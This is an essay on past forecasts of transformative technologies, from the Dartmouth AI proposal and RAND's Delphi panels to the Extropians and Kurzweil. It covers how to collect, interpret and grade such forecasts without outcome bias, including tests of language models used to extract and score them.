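# What Past Forecasts of Transformative Technology Teach Forecasters of Advanced AI

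## Who forecast transformative technology before, and what they expected

A transformative technology is one that people expect to change economic and social life about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Since the 1950s, several groups of scientists, planners and enthusiasts have forecast such technologies, including thinking machines, cities in orbit, factories that build goods atom by atom, and lifespans with no fixed limit. Many of them gave dates, and many of those dates have passed, so their forecasts are useful to anyone judging forecasts of advanced AI (AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work).

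Six groups produced most of the forecasts that people still quote. They shared members and ideas, so their errors should not count as independent.

### The first AI researchers

Artificial intelligence got its name from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), in which McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues proposed a two-month workshop for ten people at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. They thought a well-chosen group could make "a significant advance" in that time on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language, form abstractions or improve themselves.

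In November 1957 Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music that critics admired. He also expected machines to handle the whole range of problems that human minds handle "in a visible future", but gave no year. Simon and Newell published the address as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

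In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, or roughly 13 to 30 years. His guess assumed that one would be built within a century, which he thought more likely than not. He expected such a machine to design a better one, leading to an "explosion". In 1962 he predicted this for 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far beyond human intellect around 1994, give or take ten years.

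In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) went back to the original texts and found the field less uniformly optimistic than its reputation. His examples include a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists on when computers would show adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said longer than that. He also quotes J. C. R. Licklider, who in 1960 reported an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would do little militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider expected people and computers to work in partnership for perhaps 15 years before machines could manage alone, though he wrote that "the 15 may be 10 or 500".

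After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The US defence research agency cut its AI funding, and the British government ended support for AI research at all but two universities. Funding returned in the early 1980s for expert systems, programs that capture a specialist's decisions in one narrow job. Muehlhauser reads that boom as mostly commercial and little concerned with general intelligence. AI researchers themselves introduced the phrase "AI winter" at a 1984 panel to warn colleagues against a second round of inflated promises, and the field became much more cautious about predicting dates.

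### RAND and the Hudson Institute

Forecasting was part of the work at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that began as an arm of the US Air Force. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, tried out the Delphi technique, in which experts answer questionnaires separately, see a summary of everyone's answers along with the dissenters' reasons, and answer again. They approached about 150 people and got replies from 82, of whom 42 worked or consulted for RAND. Six panels each answered four rounds of questionnaires.

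On the science panel, each expert spread probabilities over a set of future periods, and Gordon and Helmer calculated the year by which that expert gave the event even odds. They reported the median of those years and the range that held the middle half. For reliable weather forecasts, an early round gave a median of 1975 and a range of 1972 to 1988. That range measures how much the experts disagreed with one another, not how unsure each expert was. If all of them had been very unsure but had the same even-odds year, the range would have been zero.

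The panels expected a permanent base on the Moon, automatic translation, and wide acceptance of personality-altering drugs by 1984. By 2000, they expected fusion power, people on Mars, general immunisation against bacterial and viral disease, and "high-IQ machines". Gordon and Helmer did not claim that these forecasts were reliable, and they conceded that their method could not predict unexpected breakthroughs. Helmer co-founded a forecasting organisation in 1968, according to the Institute for the Future's *Our Future History*.

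Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist from RAND, co-founded the Hudson Institute in 1961. In 1967 he and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 innovations they called very likely by the end of the century and 25 less likely ones. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016) reproduces some of the 100, which range from pervasive business use of computers to human hibernation lasting months or years. Time's *The Futurists* reported that futurists expected machines to make everyone in the United States, in effect, independently wealthy by 2000, and that Kahn foresaw a pleasure-oriented society full of "wholesome degeneracy".

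### Space settlements and molecular machines

Gerard O'Neill, a physicist at Princeton, began studying space colonies in 1969, when he asked the keener students in an introductory course how large a habitat people could build in space, and the answer was miles in size. In *The Colonization of Space*, O'Neill (1974) proposed pairs of rotating cylinders, made largely from lunar material with the technology of the 1970s. He gave 1988 as the earliest possible date for a first community of 10,000 people, and thought one of up to 20 million was possible by 2008.

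Keith and Carolyn Henson founded the L5 Society in Tucson in 1975 to promote space settlement. L5 is a point on the Moon's orbit where gravity would hold a settlement in place. Brandt-Erichsen (1994) recalls in *Brief History of the L5 Society* that members expected to live in space themselves, and the society's first newsletter gave its long-range goal as disbanding "in a mass meeting at L5". In 1976 John Yardley, NASA's head of space flight, said that a colony of 10,000 could exist by 1990 if the public supported it. The Hudson Institute, a futurist think tank, expected colonies too, judging by a headline in the society's December 1975 newsletter, archived by the National Space Society: "Hudson Institute Predicts Building Space Colonies".

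The L5 Society merged with another group in 1987 to form the National Space Society, and O'Neill died in 1992. The Space Review's *Yesterday's Future* (2026) looks back at a 1976 magazine story by Isaac Asimov, set in 2026 in an orbiting city of a kind nobody has built, and concludes that the movement never grew beyond "a few thousand daydreamers". That is slightly unfair, since the L5 Society had close to 10,000 names in its membership database at the start of the 1980s.

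Eric Drexler and Chris Peterson were volunteer lobbyists for the L5 Society who helped keep the United States out of a United Nations treaty on the Moon. Drexler then turned from very large structures to tiny machines. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) describes the molecular assembler, which would build products by placing molecules with atomic precision. He and Peterson founded the Foresight Institute the same year to prepare for the technology. Many L5 members followed them, according to the Foresight Institute's *Archival site for L5 Society newsletters history images*.

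*Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, a set of answers from the 1990s by Hibbert, Eder and colleagues, describes what enthusiasts expected. They looked forward to desktop factories that could copy themselves in hours, and to robots small enough to enter a cell and repair its DNA, which would end ageing and disease. David Krieger, who wrote that answer, thought all this could arrive in as little as ten years, but guessed 20 or 25. Such factories have not yet been built.

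### The Extropians and the singularity writers

Extropians wanted to use technology to overcome biological limits, including death. Max More and Tom Morrow started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and the Extropy Institute in 1990. According to *The Subculture*, the community grew over this period from a few dozen people to a couple of hundred. The Observer (1995) described them as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians. Their influence came mainly from an email list, where they discussed cryonics, nanotechnology, digital money and copying minds into computers. In 1995 seven of them, including Drexler, predicted when developments such as indefinite lifespans would arrive. A later email list, SL4, focused on the technological singularity.

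The word "singularity" has had several meanings. Some Extropians used it for the time when technological progress would be fastest. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the term, used it for the horizon beyond which people can say nothing useful about the future. Hibbert and colleagues pointed out that this horizon would presumably move forward as time passed, so nobody could ever check a date for it. Vinge did give dates for the singularity's cause, writing in a 1993 essay that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

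Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil reached their dates by extending the trend in computing power until it met an estimate of the brain's. Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) has human-equivalent hardware in a supercomputer by about 2010 and in a personal computer by about 2030. Kurzweil has long held to 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. Hibbert and colleagues set out a version of the sum as it looked in 1998:

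- A brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, with 1,000 connections each, firing at most 1,000 times a second. That makes 10<sup>17</sup> bits a second.
- A good chip managed about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup>, and the cost of hiring one engineer would buy about 100 computers, which gives 2 × 10<sup>12</sup>.
- The gap is a factor of 50,000. If performance for the price doubles every two years, 16 doublings close it, and that takes 32 years.

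The calculation gives a date of about 2030, near the most common guess they reported, 2035. It estimates when hardware might be cheap enough, but not how long anyone would need to find the software. The firing-rate figure is also a maximum, so the brain estimate could be far off in either direction.

The singularity writers were never much of an organisation, and Kurzweil is still defending his dates. The Extropy Institute closed in 2006 and declared its mission essentially complete. More, in a comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress, disputes the idea that the Extropians achieved little and credits them with Bitcoin, among other things. (Bitcoin's inventor has never been identified for certain, although several of the usual candidates were on the list.)

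The Extropians' clearest legacy is in arguments about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson all took part in Extropian discussions. Hanson still hosts *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), drawn from two weeks of debate on the Extropians list. Yudkowsky replied to Vinge, Bostrom, Hanson and More in *Singularity Analysis*. He co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, and in 2001 his probability curve for the singularity peaked at 2008 to 2010. The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organisations to work on AI risk. Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* (2014) and founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which sponsored Yudkowsky's community blog Less Wrong. Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues later filled a book with their disagreement over how suddenly AI would take off.

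Some members of the Extropians list came from earlier groups. Minsky had co-written the Dartmouth proposal, and Drexler had been in the L5 Society. Citizendium's *L5 Society* records that by the late 1990s most of the society's early activists expected the singularity to come before any space colony. Of the 65 published forecasts of human-level AI that Muehlhauser sorted, 18 came from this circle of 1990s futurists. Counting these as 18 separate opinions overstates the evidence.

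### Possibility, date and consequences

A forecast of a transformative technology normally claims that the technology is possible, that it will arrive by some date, and that it will change society in some particular way. Each claim can fail without the others. O'Neill's paper separates them unusually clearly. It covers the engineering (steel cables, soil depth, air pressure), then gives a table of earliest dates, and then lists benefits that include clean energy and high living standards for everyone. The missed dates are almost no evidence about whether the cylinders would hold together, and a sound cylinder would not have shown that anyone wanted to move into one.

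Simon's chess forecast was likewise right about what was possible but wrong about when. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, 30 years after Simon's deadline. Many early researchers had also believed that a program that mastered chess would have reached the core of human intelligence, but Deep Blue could only play chess.

Forecasters can also expect too little. Gordon and Helmer did not include electronic delivery of newspapers to the home until their sketch of the year 2100, but people were reading the news on home computers in the 1990s. Their panel also missed most of what electronic delivery would do to newspapers, because it had pictured a machine in the house that printed the paper.

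### Calibration and base rates

Suppose a builder tells every customer that she is 90% sure of finishing their new kitchen on time. If she finishes only 12 of 20 kitchens on time, or 60%, she is overconfident. She would be well calibrated if she finished 18, because things she gives a 90% chance would then happen about 90% of the time. Promising a date range that is too narrow, such as "between the 1st and the 5th of June", is also overconfident.

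Most people are overconfident, like the builder. A much-cited review of early experiments, which Muehlhauser summarises, found that when untrained people said they were 90% sure of their answers to medium or hard general-knowledge questions, they were right 70% to 80% of the time. Measuring overconfidence takes many answers. One missed date is weak evidence against a forecaster who allowed for missing it, just as one late kitchen is weak evidence against a builder who gave a 10% chance of finishing late. Many of the forecasters above gave a single date with no probability, so we can only guess how well calibrated they were.

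The next customer ignores the builder's assurances and looks up the builder's past jobs. The builder finished 12 of 20 kitchens on time, so the customer estimates a 60% chance that the new one will be on time too. The 20 kitchens are the reference class, the set of past cases with which the customer compares the new one, and 60% is the base rate, how often the event happened in that set. But the customer's house is old. Eight of the 20 kitchens were in old houses, and the builder finished only two of those on time, so the base rate for old houses is 25%. Those eight jobs are more like the new one, but eight is a small sample. For advanced AI, it is much less clear which past cases are most similar. Two obvious candidates are earlier forecasts of AI and forecasts of every transformative technology, and they may give different base rates.

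## Collecting old forecasts without choosing them by outcome

Arguments about whether anyone can foresee technology tend to rely on anecdotes, which are weak evidence of how often experts are right because people pick them already knowing the outcome. A pessimist might mention Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, who in 1933 called the idea of harnessing atomic energy "moonshine", while an optimist might mention a forecast that came true.

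Aird's *Failures in technology forecasting?* examines blunders that writers on AI risk often cite. The philosopher Toby Ord and Eliezer Yudkowsky both use the cases of Rutherford, Enrico Fermi and Wilbur Wright. In 1939 Fermi, a physicist, called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", and a few years later he was running the first reactor. But when someone asked him what he meant by "remote", he said ten percent, and events with a ten percent chance sometimes happen. Wright said in a 1908 speech that he had predicted in 1901 that nobody would fly for 50 years. He flew in 1903, but he may have embellished the story of his prediction. One commenter replied that Aird's facts all supported Ord and Yudkowsky and that the rest was speculation, which is fair for the Wright case.

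Even four clear blunders would be weak evidence about how often experts are wrong, for a reason Aird gives in a footnote. Suppose experts have made 10,000 forecasts about technology. If they were right 99% of the time, there are 100 blunders to find, and if they were right 1% of the time, there are 9,900. Anyone looking for four blunders will find them in either case, so finding them barely helps to distinguish the two. Four blunders in a random sample of four forecasts would be much stronger evidence, because the chance of that is about 96% if experts are wrong 99% of the time, but one in 100 million if they are wrong 1% of the time.

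A single blunder proves that a confident expert can be wrong. Ord needed to show little more than that, because he was advising us not to bet our lives on experts' confident denials.

A famous correct forecast can be a sign of poor judgement. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) used a formal model to show this for forecasts of extreme events, and found the same pattern in two lab experiments and in professional forecasts from the Wall Street Journal. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that extreme events are rare, and the people most likely to predict them are those who overreact to what they have just seen. If stock market crashes come once in 20 years, a pundit who predicts one every January will have called the last crash, but will also have made 19 false alarms that people forget.

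### Choosing the sample first

Collectors can keep outcomes from biasing their sample by choosing it with a rule that ignores whether forecasts came true, and writing the rule down before they look at any results. The rule might be to include every issue of a magazine from 1967, or everything one author wrote about technology in a decade. Collectors find the original text of each item and record every forecast in it, including the dull ones, with the exact words, the date, any conditions and any probability. A forecast that is too vague to grade should stay on the list as ungraded, because otherwise collectors can easily drop embarrassing forecasts by calling them vague.

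Choosing whose forecasts to collect can also introduce bias unintentionally. When Jonny Spicer of Sage, a non-profit that builds forecasting tools, asked readers *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see*, one reader wanted Spicer to choose in "some random-ish way". The reader could have named Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI, but admitted that the only reasons would be disagreeing with Marcus and expecting his record to look bad.

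In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade the forecasts of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. This was a better starting point because he did not choose the writers for having been right. He had half remembered that science fiction had a "Big Three" and looked up who they were, and they were famous for their stories. Arb collected 475 files of their books, essays and interviews, about a third of their nonfiction, and searched them by pattern-matching and by hand for every forecast it could find. That third was what was available in digital form, so it was not a random sample. If publishers tend to reprint essays that have aged well, Arb's sample would make all three writers look more accurate than they were.

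In *Futurist predictions*, Luu started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. A copy of that list, Cliffipedia's *List of futurologists*, is described on its page as "a jumble", which suits this purpose because the names are at least not ranked by accuracy. The list does favour famous people, though, and some of them may have become famous by making bold predictions. Everyone Luu took from the list turned out to have a poor record, which left no good forecasters to compare them with. Luu therefore drew on memory to add people with decent records, such as Bill Gates and the programmer Steve Yegge, and admitted that this could bias the comparison.

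Choosing forecasters by outcome biases part of Luu's analysis. It doesn't affect the finding that the listed futurists did badly, because Luu chose them before grading them. Luu's other conclusion, that accurate forecasters knew their subjects deeply, is weaker because Luu picked that group for its accuracy. There may be many people with deep knowledge and terrible records who did not come to mind.

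Deliberately chosen examples, like Ord's or the ones Ben Garfinkel has used to question Yudkowsky's own judgement, can show that a kind of error happens, but they cannot show how often it happens. They also give people something specific to argue about.

### Early AI in the original words

The first AI researchers make a good exercise, because most people who discuss them quote the same handful of lines.

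People usually quote only the chess forecast from Simon's 1957 address, leaving out the other predictions. The chess forecast included an exception in case the rules barred computers from competing. Simon also predicted that within ten years most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about such programs. Gigerenzer and Goldstein mention that the speech drew heavy criticism from psychologists and mathematicians. Someone looking for famous blunders would probably skip the psychology forecast, but the record should include it because it had the same deadline as the chess one.

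Copies of a forecast also pick up errors. A recollection on the Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* page puts the chess forecast in 1956, in an inaugural address as president of the operations researchers' society. The forecast was made at the 1957 banquet, according to the journal that printed Simon and Newell's predictions. In 1997, someone reposted the predictions to the Extropians' email list as *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, using the text from a lecturer's web notes rather than the journal.

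In his other famous line, from 1960, Simon predicted that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". The entry *Herbert A. Simon* in the online archive Boys Who Cried AI quotes the line without its context and dates it 1965, which moves the deadline from 1980 to 1985. In the original, Simon was working out who would do which jobs in 1980. He thought people would keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, driving earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving, and services that depend on meeting face to face.

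Muehlhauser concludes from this that Simon may not have meant human-level AI. That seems a little generous, because people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines are better at every job, just as a lawyer who types faster than any secretary may still leave the typing to a secretary. The context softens Simon's forecast about employment but leaves his forecast about what machines could do about as bold as it sounds.

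Minsky's statements became bolder over time. In 1961, he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. By 1967, he was "convinced" that a solution would come within a generation. A collector who had only the 1967 statement would overestimate how confident he was in 1961.

Some of his colleagues were much less optimistic. At a 1961 panel, Minsky said it was possible, though he doubted it, that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could match a person in fairly broad areas if it had more memory. John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines getting smarter than people and taking over was "a long way in the future", if it ever came.

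The most embarrassing early forecast may not be genuine. *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a Life magazine feature (Darrach, 1970), quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years". The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and a few months later it would be a genius.

Muehlhauser collected reasons to doubt the statement attributed to Minsky. According to one history of the field, Minsky vehemently denied it as soon as he saw it in print. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot in the article, said that Darrach wrote as if he had watched it hurrying from office to office, although the team had been changing computers and had demonstrated nothing. Darrach also misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and thought that a machine that could barely travel down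 a straight corridor could roam the Moon for months.

Minsky's own account is not fully documented either. He later said the quotation was "made up", and that he had agreed at the time with John McCarthy's statement that an intelligent system would take four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing that statement before 1981, and in 2016 he was still asking for a copy of the long rebuttal that Minsky reportedly wrote.

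So Minsky might have said it, or something like it. It makes sense to mark the forecast as disputed and calculate any results both with and without it. The *Marvin Minsky* entry in Boys Who Cried AI instead lists it as a closed case with a 1978 deadline and leaves out the denial.

The article also contains much that people who quote it leave out. Darrach reports that many computer scientists thought talk of autonomous machines was "cybernetic hoopla", and that others in AI found Minsky's dates wishful and asked for 15 years. Darrach also predicts in passing that a chess program called Mac Hack would probably "master the masters" in four or five years. That prediction would be much easier to grade than the Minsky quotation, and there is no dispute about who wrote it.

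### What published forecasts leave out

Reading forecasts in the original does not correct for the views of people who never published one. Muehlhauser points out that the great majority of early AI papers contain no prediction of how fast the field would move. Researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to publish a prediction, so even a complete collection of published forecasts could overrepresent optimists.

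A survey reduces this problem by asking people who would not have volunteered a date. In the 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, just over a quarter expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and the median answer fell between 1992 and 2022. Someone who read Life magazine in 1970 could easily have concluded that the experts expected such computers by 1985.

Nobody seems to have asked the survey's 67 respondents how confident they were. They also answered at about the time the field was losing its early optimism, so their answers may not match what researchers thought in 1957 or 1967. Muehlhauser knew of no other expert survey on the question conducted before 2005.

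Collecting more forecasts helps less if they come from the same few places. Contractors working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put together the collection of 65 forecasts that Muehlhauser later sorted. Besides the 18 from the 1990s futurists, five came from the earliest AI scientists and 23 from interviews that a transhumanist, Alexander Kruel, carried out in 2011 and 2012. Those three clusters make up 46 of the 65, or about 70%. (Muehlhauser's page counts 29 "other" forecasts, which would bring the total to 75. Nineteen fits both the total and the percentage, so 29 is probably a slip.)

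Kruel asked his interviewees more or less the same questions within two years, so the interviews are closer to one survey than to 23 forecasts found separately, even though the interviewees were a varied group that included the mathematician Timothy Gowers and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Most of the interviews appeared on Less Wrong, a site that the institute had created, and the contractors were presumably collecting what was easy to find. Muehlhauser came across several qualifying forecasts that were missing from the collection.

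The collection also has few forecasts from some periods. It has only three from between 1971 and 1992, two by Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three extend trends in computing power. Three forecasts from two people are weak evidence of how expectations changed over those two decades.

### Extracting forecasts with language models

Arb's project took about eight person-weeks, including five to gather the texts. Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* tested whether a language model could extract and grade forecasts, using one newspaper article by Asimov. Arb's readers had found 14 forecasts in the article. The model found 15, matching 10 of Arb's, and gave 7 of those 10 the same score as Arb had. It missed two forecasts about birth rates and two about space. Spicer had told it to extract only forecasts related to technology, which may explain why it missed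 those about birth rates. The model may have merged the space forecasts with others.

Fourteen forecasts is a very small sample. Spicer also adjusted the prompt a few times to bring the scores closer to Arb's, so agreement on a new article would probably be lower. In repeated runs on the same article, GPT-4o found between 6 and 17 forecasts, even with settings meant to make its output repeatable, and the stronger o1 found between 12 and 17.

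Spicer's *Evaluating what 2026 looks like so far* (2025) reports a later, larger test on a scenario that the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Spicer found 33 forecasts by hand. OpenAI's o3-mini produced 29, of which Spicer judged 23 valid, including two that Spicer had missed, one of which contained the word "predict". Some of the model's errors would distort a track record badly. It merged separate forecasts into one, gave a forecast a 2030 deadline that was nowhere in the text, and graded a forecast for 2030 as though that year had already passed.

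The model's grades were generally poor, differing from Spicer's by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. Spicer had graded the forecasts for 2022 and 2023 as 12 right, 5 ambiguous and 2 wrong, so giving every forecast the middle mark would have produced an average gap of about 0.74, and giving them all full marks would have produced a gap of 0.47. The model had no web search and is well behind the models of late 2026, so newer ones would probably do much better, but it is still worth comparing their grades with a constant grade.

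For very large collections, a small classifier can flag sentences about the future for people to read. *Detecting Future-related Contexts of Entity Mentions* (2025) describes a dataset of 19,540 sentences, half of them about the future. The best of the standard transformer models in the test had an F1 score of 0.913. (F1 combines how many of the flagged sentences are correct with how many of the correct ones the classifier finds, and 1 is perfect.)

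Most books have far fewer such sentences. Suppose one sentence in 50 is about the future, and the classifier mislabels 9% of those sentences and 9% of the rest. In 1,000 sentences, it would flag about 18 of the 20 that are about the future and about 88 that are not. Somebody would still have to read those 106 sentences, though that is much quicker than reading all 1,000, and even a correctly flagged sentence may only be about next week's meeting.

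The largest of these exercises, Karpathy's *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight* (2025), selected articles by date. It covered every front-page article from December 2015 on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, at 30 a day for 31 days. GPT-5.1 went through all 930 articles and their comment threads in about an hour, for about $58. Karpathy told the model to research what had happened since, give awards for the most prescient and most wrong comments, and grade individual commenters.

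Karpathy chose the threads without regard to outcome, but the model chose which comments to grade after looking up the outcomes, and it had no instruction to list every forecast. Forecasts could therefore still be selected by outcome within each thread. It would help to extract the forecasts from the 2015 text alone in one run and grade them in a second. Karpathy also reports no comparison with human graders. Two people could grade 30 of the 930 threads in a few days, without seeing the model's grades, and comparing the two sets of grades would show roughly how far to trust the rest.

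## Turning old statements into claims that can be graded

Few authors of old forecasts worded them tightly enough for anyone to grade them as they stand. Ray Kurzweil's are good ones to practise on, because several people have graded them and got wildly different results. Kurzweil puts his own accuracy at 86%, and Luu puts it at 7%. Much of that gap comes from choices that a grader can make openly, before looking at what happened. A careful grader would:

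1. Start from the original passage, and split it wherever one part could come true without the other.
2. Fix the deadline. If the author gave none, assign one by a rule that covers every undated forecast. Decide how late a forecast can be and still count.
3. Write down what would count as true, including what "most" or "common" means, which country the forecast covers, and what evidence would settle it.
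4. Keep one mark for "cannot be judged" and a different one for "nobody has looked it up".
5. Have several people grade the statements separately, each in a random order, because volunteers often give up partway and would otherwise all grade the same opening statements.
6. Report how often the graders disagree.

Raw agreement between graders can be misleading when most forecasts are wrong. If two people each mark 90% of statements false at random, they will still agree on about 82%. Measures such as Cohen's kappa correct for chance agreement.

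*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) proposes a fuller scheme for breaking down predictions and tests it on five cases, including Kurzweil's.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a book from the late 1990s, Kurzweil forecast that most portable computers in 2009 would not have keyboards. A critic marked this false, but Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, marks it correct because he counts phones, tablets, cameras and music players as portable computers. The text around the forecast partly supports him, since it describes devices that make phone calls and give directions, which sounds like a phone but not much like a camera.

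A gradable version might read, "In 2009, more than half of the phones, tablets and laptops in use in the United States had no physical keyboard with a key for each letter." That is probably true, but it would be false if the claim covered only laptops and tablets.

### Kurzweil's own count

Kurzweil has graded the book's forecasts for 2009 more than once. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* gives a version with 108 forecasts, of which he called 89 "entirely correct" and 13 "essentially correct", or 94% in total. In the version dated October 2010, he counted 147 forecasts and rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The 86% combines the first two groups, which make up 127 of the 147.

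Kurzweil mostly used the grade "essentially correct" for forecasts that were late but that he thought likely to come true in the next year or two, so his grades depended partly on new forecasts. He defends this by citing his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. If one first passes in 2033, Kapor wins the money, but Kurzweil thinks his own picture of the future will have been the right one, because his critics expect him to be wrong by decades or centuries.

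That's a fair point about who understood the future better, but it doesn't make the date right. Kurzweil writes that he took up forecasting because bad timing makes most inventions fail, so by his own account a few years can matter a lot.

Removing those 12 lowers his score only to 78%. He is more generous with some of the forecasts he calls entirely correct. One was that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". His evidence includes phones in shirt pockets and a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets, but a device carried in a pocket is not embedded in the clothing. He also mentions health monitors woven into underwear, which were embedded but not common.

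Alex Knapp graded Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 in Forbes and found most of them wrong, according to The New Atlantis. In a reply that appears in 33rd Square's *Ray Kurzweil Defends His Predictions* (2012), Kurzweil called Knapp's headline "blatantly inaccurate" and repeated his figure of 127 out of 147. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, later presented the 86% as covering the predictions Kurzweil had made "since the 1990's", although it covers only one book's forecasts for one year.

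### The volunteers' grades

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, wanted graders with less at stake. He split the 2009 forecasts into 172 statements, and *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong 2013) reports how nine volunteers graded them on a five-point scale: true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false and false. Each volunteer received the statements in a different random order and graded as many as they liked. Together they produced 531 grades, about three per statement.

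Armstrong gave Kurzweil's forecasts two extra years, until 2011, to come true, and told the graders to consider only the United States unless a statement named another place. The graders had to decide what a reader in 1999 would have understood by words like "routinely". They were told not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt or mark a forecast down for being obvious.

Of the volunteers' grades, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, had nearly the same instructions but graded much more harshly, with 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Its members could choose which statements to grade, but together they covered all but one of the 172, so the difference comes mostly from who was grading, not from which statements they chose.

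Splitting a statement into separate claims also affects its score. Kurzweil forecast that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be "predominantly conventional". One volunteer marked the first part false and the second true. The two parts together score 50%, but a single forecast combining them would score zero. The second part is also hardly a forecast, since it only says that local roads would stay mostly the same.

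Armstrong (2020), in *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019*, repeated the exercise with the same book's forecasts for 2019. The 34 graders, 24 of whom graded all 105 statements, gave 3,078 grades in total. Kurzweil did much worse this time. About half the grades were "false", which Armstrong describes as more than half strongly wrong. Another 15% were "weakly false", 12% were "weakly true" and 12% were "true".

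To measure disagreement, Armstrong numbered the scale from 1 to 5 and calculated the standard deviation of the grades for each statement. The standard deviation is 0 if everyone agrees and 2 if half say "true" and half say "false". The average was 0.97, about what you would get if half the graders chose "weakly true" and half "weakly false". That is a lot of disagreement, especially since the average includes statements that nearly everyone thought were false. The graders agreed perfectly on only five statements, all of which they graded "false", and at least four of those were about virtual reality or simulated touch.

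The graders disagreed most about a forecast that computing would be so widespread that a student not having a computer "is rarely an issue". The standard deviation of their grades was 1.7, roughly what you get when a quarter of graders choose one end of the scale and three-quarters choose the other. Even graders who agreed on the facts about computers in schools could disagree about what "rarely" means or which students to count.

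### Luu's 7%

Luu graded a different list, the bulleted forecasts on Wikipedia's page about Kurzweil, because Diamandis had cited that page to support the 86% figure. The list covers several books and has deadlines from 1985 to 2019, with more forecasts due in 2019 than in any other year. Luu judged 59 of the forecasts and found 4 correct, or 7 out of 62 when some arguable ones were included.

The Wikipedia entries are paraphrases, and some are easier to mark wrong than the originals. The disputed statement about students appears there as "All students have access to computers". Luu marked that wrong, although it is true in some places, and it clearly is wrong as written. But Kurzweil had allowed for some students not having computers.

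Another of Kurzweil's forecasts, in paraphrase, was that there would be computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu marked it wrong because the "and" required all four sizes and only the book-sized computers existed. Kurzweil called it essentially correct, citing small book-sized computers and an iPod nano "not much larger than a credit card". His original wording was that computers with high-resolution displays would "range from" rings and pins up to a thin book. That wording still requires computers at both ends of the range, so Luu's verdict is right for the original too.

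The same strictness works badly on a forecast Kurzweil made for 2019: "Massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms are in wide use." Luu marked this wrong too, again because the "and" requires both halves to be true. Neural networks were in very wide use by 2019, and a commenter on Armstrong's first set of results thought people in 1999 would have dismissed the idea. If the sentence were split in two, the half about neural nets would be one of Kurzweil's best forecasts, and the half about genetic algorithms would be much weaker. Grading them as one claim gives him no credit for foreseeing something most people did not.

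Luu also chose not to look up a few forecasts, reasoning that Kurzweil's score was already too low for them to matter. They probably wouldn't, but a grader who stops checking because of the running score could easily introduce bias.

| Grader | What they graded | Lateness allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, in IEEE Spectrum | 108 forecasts for 2009 | Some, as "essentially correct" | 94% correct or essentially correct |
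| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 forecasts for 2009 | A year or two, as "essentially correct" | 86% correct or essentially correct |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 statements for 2009 | Two years | 42% of grades true or weakly true |
| Armstrong's Youtopia group | 171 of the same statements | Two years | 30% of grades true or weakly true |
| Armstrong's 34 graders | 105 statements for 2019 | None | 24% of grades true or weakly true |
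| Luu | 59 forecasts for 1985 to 2019, from Wikipedia | None | 7% correct |

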